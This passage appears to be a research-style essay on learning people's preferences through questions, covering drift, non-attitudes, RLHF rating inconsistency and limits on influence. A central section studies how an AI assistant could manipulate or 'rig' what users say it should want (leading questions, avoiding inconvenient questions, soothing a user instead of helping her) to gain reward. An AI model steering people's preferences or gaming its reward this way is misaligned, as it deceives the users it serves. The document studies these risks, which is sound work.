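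Keswani and colleagues also tested two kinds of random variation. When people weighed the features the same way each time but made random errors, the Bayesian method still beat randomly chosen questions. When the weights varied between questions, active learning helped only if the variation was small. Active learning therefore may not reduce the number of questions needed for someone who decides differently each time.

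They suggest ignoring some of the early answers or giving recent answers more weight. Either can help if the assistant wants to know Anna's current attitude. Suppose every new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 20%, and Anna's attitude drifts steadily by $50 per question. The estimate eventually lags about four questions, or $200, behind her current attitude. Its expected squared error settles at about 0.151, the same as the best plain average achieves for her original attitude. After that, more questions neither increase nor reduce the error, but Anna's attitude continues to drift as the assistant asks them.

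Some randomness can help a learner recover when a person's interests change. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that selects information from product reviews to match what a reader cares about. In a simulation, a reader's interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another. The system's estimates lagged behind this change, but a version that selected information partly at random recovered better than one that did not. A learner that always acts on its current estimate may rarely see evidence against it.

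*PEARL* reports a similar benefit in a simulation where 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences during the first three of ten rounds. The method explored more while preferences were changing, and finished 3.6 percentage points ahead of one that always acted on its best guess. Exploring also means asking more questions that seem unnecessary at the time, which may not be worthwhile if the questions caused the change.

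In all of these simulations, preferences changed at times the researchers had set, regardless of what the system asked. The results therefore show how well a learner copes with change, but not how many questions it should ask. To find a limit, researchers would have to make the chance of a change depend on the questions. For example, if every question had a 2% chance of changing Anna's weights, the probability that all her answers came from the same weights would be 68% after 20 questions and 37% after 50.

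## Why an agent might steer the answers, and the proposal to ask only one short question

Most of the changes described so far were accidents, but an assistant may also gain from changing what people say. Suppose Anna's assistant earns credit whenever it finds her a job that fits the preferences it has on record. Jobs with long hours are easy to find, but few jobs finish at five. If a few questions about her career would lead Anna to say she cares most about salary, the assistant could ask them and then quickly earn its credit by finding her a well-paid job with long hours.

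Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. An agent that does both at once has a reason to manipulate what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) note in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that agents usually do the two at separate stages, which removes the conflict. The conflict returns when an assistant keeps questioning Anna while it searches for jobs.

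The assistant could mislead Anna without planning to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives separately from intent, and counts a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. If leading questions earn more reward, training will tend to make them more common. The paper's example is recommender systems, which could gain from making their users more predictable. Repeated questions may make Anna more predictable too, so an assistant trained to predict her answers could end up asking more questions.

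### A leading question that pays

Suppose an agent takes lunch orders. Sixty per cent of people prefer soup, and the agent scores 4 points for serving it to one of them. The other 40% prefer curry, and the agent scores 10 points for serving it to one of them. It scores nothing for serving the wrong dish. If the agent asks a neutral question and everyone answers truthfully, its expected score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10, or 6.4.

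Now suppose it asks, "Would you like to try our famous curry?" Everyone who wanted curry says yes, and so do two-thirds of the people who wanted soup, so 80% of people order curry. The agent's score depends on which preference its designers count.

| What the designers count | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| What the person says | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| What the person wanted before the question | 6.4 | 4.8 |

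The agent does better with the leading question under the first rule. Under the second, it gets no credit for the 40% of people who switched to curry, so it does better with the neutral question. The agent has the same abilities in both cases, and only the scoring rule determines which question it asks.

The agent's incentive to steer also depends on how much the dishes differ in value. If each were worth 6 points to the people who wanted it, both questions would score 6 under the first rule, and the agent would gain nothing by steering people. Designers therefore have most reason to worry when some preferences are much easier or more rewarding to satisfy than others, as with Anna's two kinds of job.

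The same incentive can affect how many questions the agent asks. Suppose instead that one leading question persuades half of the people who wanted soup, and each repetition persuades half of those who still do. If the score counts what people say, it rises to 8.2 after one question, 9.1 after two and 9.55 after three. If it counts what they wanted at the start, it falls to 5.2, 4.6 and 4.3. If each question also deducts half a point, an agent scored on what people say will stop after two, because a third would add only 0.45. That decision depends on how many more people the agent can persuade and has nothing to do with how much it has learned.

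### Rigging and influencing

*Learning and manipulating learning* uses a coin that determines an agent's goal to explain the difference between learning and steering. Before the agent looks, heads and tails are equally likely, so it can't expect one result more than the other. Looking makes the agent certain of its goal. Turning the coin to heads also makes it certain, but then the agent has chosen the result.

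Armstrong and colleagues make this precise. A reward function, *R*, gives a score to every possible history, meaning everything the agent does and observes from start to finish. A learning process gives the probability of each reward function after each history, *h*. The average reward function after a history is:

e(*h*) = sum over *R* of P(*R* | *h*) × *R*

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which question to ask. The learning process is unriggable if the following sum is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far:

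sum over *h* of P(*h* | what has happened so far, policy) × e(*h*)

In the lunch example, the neutral question gives an average of 0.6 × the soup function + 0.4 × the curry function. The leading question changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, so the process is riggable.

The second condition is stricter. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, *μ*, and the agent's actions merely help it discover those facts:

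P(*R* | *h*) = sum over *μ* of P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*)

To show how the conditions differ, Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the first answer it gets. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

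In the third case, each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing a parent, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the outcome, and no prior fact determines which career is right.

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns the point for losing instead. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50% either way, which makes the process unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals.

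Processes that are unriggable but influenceable are also fragile, because new information can make them riggable. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives the example of the child finding one parent's diary. If the diary suggests that the father favours medicine, the child can make a career in banking more likely by asking the mother. Similarly, if Anna's assistant learned when she tends to give which answer, it could steer her answer by choosing when to ask.

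### Pointless questions and questions left unasked

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small simulated grid. Money is one step from the agent, and a stethoscope is one step the other way. The father is one step away and the mother is two. The money is worth 10 points if the agent's goal is to be a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 point if its goal is to be a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 points. The agent treats both goals as equally likely until it asks a parent, and the first parent it asks determines its goal.

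The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. For comparison, they trained a second agent to pursue whatever goal the mother would name if the agent asked her, whether or not it actually asked.

| What the agent expects the parents to say | What the first agent does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
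| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its goal becomes "banker" only once she has said it. It therefore wastes four moves on asking her, when going straight to the money would have scored higher under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, where another policy is certain to do better by every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice if the rewards attached to its possible goals change in the right way.

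In the second case, the agent avoids asking because either answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. By staying uncertain, it can count half the value of the money. An assistant with a similar flaw might never ask Anna about Saturdays if it suspected her answer would rule out most of the jobs it had found. A limit on questions could prevent some pointless ones, but it wouldn't make the assistant ask a question it was avoiding.

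These are toy experiments in which the researchers wrote rules that rewarded steering. They show what happens under such rules, but they don't measure how often real assistants have this incentive or act on it.

### Removing the incentive

The second agent did better because its actions could not change its goal. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of a goal written in an envelope. If an agent must pursue the goal someone wrote an hour ago, it can only find out what the goal is. If it must pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own goal. If it must pursue the goal someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but it would learn nothing about its goal by doing so, so it has no reason to write there.

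Anna's assistant could similarly base its goal on how she would have answered a standard neutral question, which is the second scoring rule in the lunch example. Somebody has to choose that question, and if it is leading, the assistant will pursue the wrong goal. The assistant also needs a good estimate of an answer that Anna may never give. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

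Restricting what the agent can say is simpler. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns a reward for letting people into a private forum if they know the password. The bot can't rig the process if its only message is a fixed request for the password, but if it can send any message, it gains by telling everyone the password and then letting them in. A language model that writes its own questions has this same freedom. A fixed list of questions would remove much of it, though the model might still gain by choosing which ones to ask and when.

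Neither method protects Anna completely. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose reward is how much its teacher smiles. Even if the agent's actions can't change that goal, it can increase its reward by drugging the teacher. The learning process is sound, but the goal depends on the teacher's state of mind, which the agent can still manipulate. Similarly, an assistant with the fixed goal of making Anna satisfied with her job might ask questions that lower her expectations.

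### Assistance games and clarifying questions

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system work towards a shared goal that only the person knows at first. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents these games as a promising alternative to RLHF, partly because they remove incentives for deception. Since the agent's reward depends on the person's real goal, a misleading answer only makes that goal harder to find. In the lunch example, someone who orders curry after the leading question is as likely to have wanted soup as curry. Even an agent that knew this could score at most 4.8 after asking the leading question, so it would ask the neutral one.

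This protection depends on the goal staying the same. The games in *AssistanceZero* draw the goal from a set distribution before play begins, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the person knows the goal from the start. If Anna has never compared salary with evenings, she may have no settled goal for the assistant to discover. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change between rounds and proves fundamental limits on learning to assist in a setting it calls adaptive. In research on this kind of learning, "adaptive" usually means that later rounds can depend on what the learner did earlier, as they would if the assistant's questions changed Anna's preferences.

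The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* argues that assistance games may give an agent more room for manipulation than RLHF does. It imagines an AI cook working for someone who strongly prefers pizza to lasagne. In one version, the person ranks finished dinners. The cook might never make a good pizza, and the person might settle for lasagne, but they would probably still choose pizza if it were available. In the other version, the two cook together and the AI asks clarifying questions, which lets it mention that lasagne is healthier or more popular and perhaps change what the person wants.

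The argument is plausible, but the post includes no experiment, and the argument depends on the assumption that ranking finished dinners changes people very little. In the experiments on repeated opinions, students who circled one of two words several times gave more extreme answers afterwards. Ranking may therefore change people by accident, even if it gives the agent fewer ways to control the direction of the change. If the post is right, the assistant could have less opportunity to steer Anna with twenty comparisons between finished job descriptions than with five questions that it words as it likes. The assistant's designers would then have to limit the kind of question as well as the number.

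### One-step hypotheticals

Armstrong's own proposal, to ask short questions, would limit both accidental and deliberate changes by giving special weight to a person's first reactions. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the prompt can be a friend's remark, an email or a scene on television as well as a formal question. Any of these could make Anna imagine two situations and judge one to be better, even if she said nothing aloud.

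Armstrong requires such an intervention to be short and to be the first within a short period, such as a week. Both conditions are meant to keep the person close to their usual state and give the AI little power to change their values. The question can still be new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The aim is to learn how people would react when they first meet a problem, not what they would think if they were wiser.

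An agent can't collect many of these reactions directly, because only one question can be the first that week. Anna might answer "Would you give up $15,000 for two free evenings?" one way on Monday morning and another way on Thursday night, and she might give a third answer if the question mentioned bedtimes. Armstrong's definition covers all of these possible answers, each in an imagined week with no earlier questions. The agent would have to estimate them, and would ask few or none of the questions.

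Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, applies this to someone deciding how much they would pay for a small violin. Across many imagined questions, the prices average about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and change when the question accurately describes the violin as handmade. A real agent could ask "one, or maybe two questions at most" before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted any further answers.

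Armstrong gives no evidence for a limit of one or two questions, and the experiments described earlier don't support it as a general rule. Speaking about an issue once did not detectably make students' opinions more extreme, although a single question about what people intend to do can change what they do. The limit is better understood as a cautious assumption, which may be reasonable for an object that someone has never thought about.

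The agent would learn more from one answer by combining it with what it knows about the person from other sources. Suppose Anna says on a Sunday evening that a free hour is worth $7,000 a year to her. If the agent has noticed that she values her time about 40% more on Sundays than on weekdays, it can estimate that she would have said $5,000 on a Tuesday. The agent also learns more by asking for an amount than by asking her to choose between two jobs.

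### What one question leaves unsolved

The leading question about curry was short, and nothing came before it. An agent that gains from a particular answer can influence the answer a lot with one well-chosen question, so asking only once doesn't remove the incentive to steer. The proposal would also need either a scoring rule that doesn't reward the agent for changing the answer, or wording that the agent can't choose.

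Even an honest agent will get different answers depending on how and when it asks. Armstrong expects one-step hypotheticals to contradict one another more often than ordinary questions do, but argues that the pattern of contradictions is informative. If Anna values her evenings more whenever someone mentions bedtimes, that is evidence of why she values them. Somebody still has to decide whether the mention of bedtimes reminded her of what matters or distorted her judgement. Armstrong would consult her preferences about her own preferences, such as whether she wants to be swayed by thoughts of bedtime. Learning those preferences would take more questions or more estimates.

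A reader named Avturchin also objected that someone who has to answer a question about Neanderthal rights may pick an answer at random, then defend it later to stay consistent. The agent would then have created the preference it meant to discover. Armstrong replied that the answers would be partly hidden preferences and partly forced choices, but not completely random. He argued that the later defence hardly matters because the agent would not actually ask anyone all these questions.

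This reply deals with only half of the objection. If the agent only imagines asking Anna a question, she never gives an answer that she might later feel bound to defend. But if she would have made up her answer on the spot, even a perfect estimate would only tell the agent what she would have made up. Any question the agent does ask could still have the effect Avturchin describes, and the agent will probably ask about whatever it finds hardest to guess.

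Estimates also need data. If the assistant learned about Anna's Sundays by asking her to value other things, those questions may have changed her attitudes to those things instead. Watching what she does avoids this, but her behaviour may reveal little about choices she has never faced. Data from other people can fill some gaps, though the language model described earlier was far too confident when it estimated people's trade-offs this way. The assistant would also struggle to notice its own mistakes, because it can check an estimate of how Anna would answer a first question only by asking her that question first, which limits it to one check in each period.

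Another problem is deciding which period's reactions the assistant should pursue. If it always pursues the reactions Anna would have had before they met, nothing it does can change its goal, but it will go on using her old values after her father falls ill and her evenings become more valuable. If it updates its estimate every month, it can respond to her father's illness, but it could also gain by spending this month making Anna easier to satisfy next month. Keeping each question short would not prevent this, because the assistant could influence her in other ways between questions.

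Finally, a single question gives people little time to think. This is partly deliberate, because Armstrong wants an answer as close as possible to an "unvarnished initial reaction", though he recognises that people's views may change as they reflect. If Anna is asked only once about salary and evenings, she may think of bedtimes and forget the school holidays, her pension and the long drive home. She might need several more questions to think of them all, though that doesn't settle whether her later answer should replace her first.

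## Whether the first answer is the one that should count

The assistant's questions can contaminate Anna's answers only if she already had an attitude to describe. When the assistant first asks her to weigh salary against free evenings, she may never have compared them. If so, the assistant would have influenced her first answer less than her twentieth, but even in the first she wouldn't be describing a preference she already had.

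### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported the classic evidence that people's answers to political questions are often unstable. Researchers had asked the same Americans about political issues three times over four years. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The result would be the same if 30% of people never changed their answer and everyone else answered at random.

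Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as well as their answers in the second did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the second interview would have been the better predictor. On the most abstract issue, the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, the answers fitted a mixture of fixed opinions and random responses almost perfectly. Converse estimated that fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on this issue and that the rest gave non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion.

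*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) describes the main reply to Converse, in which Christopher Achen (1975) argued that people's attitudes are mostly stable but vague questions measure them badly. This would also explain Converse's pattern. If everyone had a fixed attitude and made a new random error in each interview, answers from the first interview would predict those from the third as well as answers from the second did.

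Converse also looked at people who had shown an interest in an issue without prompting. Their answers were much more stable, so the questions seem to have worked for people who cared about the subject. Anna, who has children and a job, may resemble them in some respects. She surely has views about bedtimes and money, but she may have none about whether an hour at home is worth $5,000 or $6,000 a year.

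### Mixed considerations and preferences made on the spot

People may also have real but conflicting opinions on an issue. For Zaller and Feldman's study, interviewers questioned 457 Americans by telephone in May 1987, and 360 of them again about a month later, on three issues, such as whether the government should guarantee everyone a good standard of living. They asked half of the people to say what came to mind before answering. Depending on the issue, 37–54% of this group raised points on both sides within one interview, and 61–79% did so across the two. The other half explained their answers afterwards. One of them, a schoolteacher, wanted more public spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June he wanted cuts because the government was too big, and he didn't mention schools.

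Zaller later developed this into the view that people carry a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones are on their mind. Suppose Anna has three reasons to prefer the better-paid job and two to prefer the free evenings, and she follows whichever reason occurs to her first. She would choose the better-paid job 60% of the time, and two of her answers to the same question would disagree 48% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gave almost the same figures for her earlier, so we could hardly tell from her choices alone which description is right.

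On this view, her first answer means less, because there is a 40% chance that it goes against most of her reasons. The assistant would need several answers, given in different circumstances, to learn how her reasons balance. A question that mentions bedtimes could also change her answer by affecting which reason she thinks of, without changing how much she cares about anything.

Zaller and Feldman found some support for the idea that considerations drive answers. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those who gave at least three of the same reasons in both interviews always took the same side, whereas 11–27% of those who repeated none switched sides. However, the groups were small and all the answers were unusually stable. The researchers suspected that the study had helped stabilize the answers by making people discuss their ideas.

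Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise a more radical argument made by the psychologist Paul Slovic in 1995. He argued that people often have no existing ranking of their options, so they construct a preference from whatever the question makes prominent. The key evidence is that different kinds of question can reverse a preference. In gambling experiments, people chose one bet over another but then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Anna might similarly choose the job with free evenings, but name a low figure when the assistant asks what salary would make up for losing them. If so, the "original" preference depends on which question the assistant asked first.

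This doesn't show that people make up all their preferences. Converse found that loyalty to a political party was far more stable than opinions about policies, and people in the kidney-allocation studies rarely changed their answers in the easy cases. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts, it stays the same when the question is reworded, it predicts what the person does, and it fits the person's related attitudes. An assistant should test for these signs sparingly, because its questions can strengthen an opinion or prompt the behaviour that seems to confirm it.

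### Ratings used to train language models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers who use RLHF should check whether people's ratings express preferences before combining them. They divide ratings into four kinds and illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In each case, one person's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

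| Kind of rating | What produces it | Example | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to give a score | A polite reply to "Hello," scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | The score depends on which standard comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the message, scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
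| Genuine preference | The person cares, but here has not settled on a view | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

The shares depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. The researchers thought a greeting gave nobody a basis for a preference, so they classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the shares don't measure how common each kind is overall.

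The proposed tests for identifying these kinds of answers in other data are to ask the same question again later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, and ask different questions about the same value. Instability over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. These tests can't detect people who answer consistently but interpret the question differently, such as when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

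The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026) and contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Three pairs of requests were essentially the same but worded differently. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

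Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in the harm data. These figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are, because similar messages can receive replies of different quality. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs the researchers started with, only 65 had identical messages and replies.

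### What filtering loses

Inconsistent ratings in the harm data tended to be lenient, so they matter more than they would if they cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points.

The second figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only 6.6 points. Simulated five-person panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by panels drawn from everyone, but panels drawn from the less consistent half also reversed 11. Some verdicts were probably so close that almost any change in the panel could have reversed them.

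The way the researchers measured inconsistency raises a bigger doubt. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy, and calculated:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random

Someone who rates five privacy requests 90 each counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who sees real differences between them and rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may count as inconsistent. A filter based on this measure might therefore remove some of the most careful raters. The measure could also explain why the consistent people seemed stricter, since rating everything in a theme as very harmful produces both a high average and a low variance.

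Filtering can also remove people who are truly undecided. Suppose 40 people in 100 always choose the better-paid job, 20 always choose the free evenings, and 40 are undecided and choose each half the time. Overall, 60% of choices are for the better-paid job. Removing the undecided people raises that figure to 67% and hides that many people could be happy with either job.

Disagreement between people contains information too. *PluriHarms* reports that models tailored to individuals predicted harm ratings better than models of the consensus. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographic, political and psychological characteristics hardly predicted their inconsistency. Filtering for consistency therefore might not exclude any particular group, but it would still exclude a more lenient point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving unreliable ratings less weight as an alternative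 to removing them, and leave open whether either method produces a better model.

### Following the first answer or the last

A filter for consistency would also treat a change of mind as an error. Suppose Anna first agrees to give up one evening hour for $5,000 a year, then refuses to give up two for $12,000. If every hour is worth the same to her, her first answer implies that an hour is worth less than $5,000, and her second that it is worth more than $6,000. She notices the mismatch, realises that she had pictured giving up an hour of housework in the first question, and corrects her first answer.

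Suppose she notices nothing, and by question 12 she is tired and follows her rule of being home by six, even when the other job pays $40,000 more.

The assistant had the least influence on her earliest answers, which is also the appeal of Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals. If it follows those answers, it avoids the tired rule but keeps the mistake about housework. If it follows her latest answers, it accepts the correction but also the tired rule. No rule based only on the order of the answers gets both cases right. Choosing the more consistent answers doesn't help either, because in both cases those are her later ones.

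Carroll and colleagues show that the choice would be hard even if the assistant knew exactly what Anna wanted at every moment. In their model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, an AI's actions can change both the world and the reward function the person uses to judge those actions. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

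In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He scores the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets a positive total from the third theory onwards. One that follows his final view has reason to convert him immediately, while one that follows his original view leaves him alone.

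Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, though this one may seem to favour the original view. The system might be giving piano lessons to someone who hates the first lesson and loves all the rest. Since the numbers are identical in both stories, the system can't use them to decide which view to follow.

Following someone's original view can also go badly. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike the life if he took it up. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. And if Bob had already believed in conspiracies when the system first interacted with him, it would keep showing them to him and try to restore his belief if he began to doubt them.

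Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. All of them can either encourage harmful influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. They suggest that standard RLHF is closest to following the final view, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them. The most cautious objective allows a way of acting only if, for every reward function *θ* the person could come to have:

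expected value of acting, judged by *θ* ≥ expected value of doing nothing, judged by *θ*

Before asking a question that might change Anna's priorities, the assistant would have to be sure that she would be glad of the result whether she ended up caring more about money or about her evenings. Doing nothing always passes this test and is often the only option that does, so the assistant might never ask her anything.

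### Asking which answer she stands by

The assistant could let Anna decide. After a break, it could show her the early and late answers, tell her how many questions came between them, and ask which she stands by. She would probably keep her correction about the housework, and she might drop the six o'clock rule once she saw that it cost her $40,000. This is the only position so far that could get both cases right.

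However, it requires another question, and Anna might defend the rule just to stay consistent. The assistant's description of how she reached her answers could also influence which one she picks.

A more basic problem is that the person judging the influence has already undergone it. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her before. If she learned what the assistant had done, she might be angry, or she might approve even though her original self would have called it manipulation.

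### Limiting the influence itself

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, change the question from which preferences a system should satisfy to how it may influence them. They regard any attempt to find out people's preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form, so they want designers to measure and limit the effect. They propose five constraints. A system should not:

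- set a person's immediate wants against their deeper values
- lead to outcomes that the person rejects when looking back
- change preferences too much or too fast
- make beliefs that shape preferences less accurate
- close off options while it is unsure what the person wants

The third constraint could act directly as a limit on questions. It compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, such as never using the system, and caps the total:

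sum over time of (distance between expected preferences with the system and under the baseline) ≤ *B*

Suppose each question adds $50 to the value Anna puts on an hour at home, as in the earlier model of steady drift. The gap is $50 after one question, $100 after two, and so on, so the gaps over *n* questions add up to $25*n*(*n* + 1). If *B* is $5,000, the assistant can ask 13 questions. Kanwal and Tran add a second cap that is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment. If that cap is $500, the assistant can ask only ten.

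These caps are invented. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to set them and let designers choose the baseline. The assistant's influence looks smaller if the baseline is an hour with a human careers adviser, who would change Anna's views too, than if it is a week of thinking alone. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it would not count the influence of a question that was equally likely to push her either way.

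The constraint also works poorly in Anna's two cases. If she comes to value her evenings more after noticing her mistake, that change uses up the allowance just as manipulation would, because a distance doesn't measure whether a change was an improvement. Her tired rule might use up none of it, since her preferences may not have moved. Limits on influence can protect Anna while the assistant learns, but it still has to decide which of her answers to believe. If a job offer expires on Friday, it has to act on one of them. Under Kanwal and Tran's fifth constraint, the assistant might ask the employer for another week, but that only postpones the decision.

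### Telling a correction from a shortcut

The assistant's simplest way to check which case it faces is to repeat a few choices after a break, in a different form. A correction should last through the break, unlike a shortcut that came from tiredness. The assistant could also offer Anna a job that finishes at ten past six and pays twice as much. If she rejects it instantly, she is probably applying a rule without thinking about the offer.

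Her reasons can help the assistant decide which answer to count if it tests them against her other choices. If she raised the value of an hour because of bedtimes, a free hour at lunchtime should still be worth much less to her than one at bedtime. Explanations alone are weaker evidence, as the kidney-allocation study showed.

It also matters whether Anna or the assistant noticed the inconsistency. Her two answers conflict only if every hour is worth the same to her, as the assistant's formula assumes. The second hour might be worth more because getting home at five instead of six lets her cook dinner with the children. If the assistant tells her that she has contradicted herself, she may change an answer that was right and end up with preferences that match the formula but suit her life less well.

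If Anna rests, sees what she would give up by following her rule, and still wants to be home by six whatever the pay, the rule is no longer a shortcut. An experiment on many users might show that the questions tend to produce such rules, but it couldn't show whether the assistant should act on hers. A pollster who wants to know what people thought before anyone asked them needs the first answer, even if it was hasty. But when the decision is about Anna's own life, there is a good case for following the view she holds once she is rested and fully informed, because she will live with the result. That case is weaker if the assistant stood to gain from the change, for example because jobs that finish by six were the easiest for it to find.

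## How to learn more while asking each person less

The assistant will have less trouble identifying which answer of Anna's meets the standard for counting, whatever that standard is, if it has asked her fewer questions. It can spread its questions over more people, ask Anna in ways that influence her less, or look for evidence that doesn't require a question, though this last option has its own drawbacks.

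### Sharing the questions among people

Suppose a company can collect 60 answers about the value of an extra hour at home. In the drift model described earlier, each answer has a random error of about $1,000, and each question adds $50 to the value a person puts on the hour. If one person gives all 60 answers, the average answer has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about $1,480 as a measure of that person's starting attitude. If ten people give six answers each, the typical error is about $180 for the group's average starting attitude. The random error in the average is equally small in both cases, but the average drift falls from $1,475 to $125.

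If the ten people stand for a larger population, the company must add a tenth of the variance between people to the expected squared error. When people typically differ from the average by $1,000, this raises the typical error to about $360. Asking 60 people one question each would lower it to about $180 again, with no drift, but finding 60 people usually costs more than asking ten people six times.

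Splitting the questions among several people limits any change that builds up over a series of questions, such as fatigue, adaptation or increasingly extreme views. It doesn't help with a leading question, which pushes everyone in the same direction from the start.

Developers of a model that serves many people may mostly need to know those people's average preferences. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM collection two years earlier. Each person compared four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. They liked the original model's first reply best 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained on everyone's earlier ratings and 31.8% for one that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Training on everyone's ratings therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

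A personal assistant can't rely on the average in the same way, because Anna may be far from it. If people typically differ by $1,000, an estimate from the ten people would typically be wrong about Anna by more than $1,000, while six answers from her would reduce the typical error to about $430. Other people's answers are still a useful starting point. Here they are as useful as about one answer from Anna, or about three if people typically differ by only $500.

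The method in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) learns from past respondents which answers tend to go together. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) first learns several scoring functions shared by all users, then needs only a few comparisons from a new user to estimate how much weight to give each function.

### Asking in ways that influence people less

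Varying the form of the questions makes it harder for Anna to take a shortcut or repeat an answer from memory. But different forms can produce different answers, as in the gambling experiments described earlier, so the assistant needs to know how each form affects her. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. People flagged more tweets when the two questions appeared on separate screens, and models trained on those answers performed better. This doesn't show that mixing several forms would have been better still.

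Varying the order matters because a question can change how people see the next one. For example, a very hateful post can make a later post seem mild. Eckman and colleagues suggest showing items in random order, which stops one order from influencing everybody but doesn't remove the effect. Random ordering mainly helps a shared model, since Anna only sees one order. It also rules out active learning, though that may be a small loss. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning did about as well as random questions when the learner's model was badly wrong about how people decided.

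According to Eckman and colleagues, survey respondents who notice that "yes" leads to follow-up questions may start falsely saying "no" to finish sooner. The assistant could save its follow-ups until Anna has answered all the main questions, so she has less chance to learn the pattern.

**Leaving time between questions** should reduce fatigue and the strengthening of attitudes that comes from rapid repetition. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing laboratory sessions with yearly surveys. Nobody seems to have randomly varied the gap to find out how long it should be. Anna's circumstances may also change during a long gap, and a job offer may expire.

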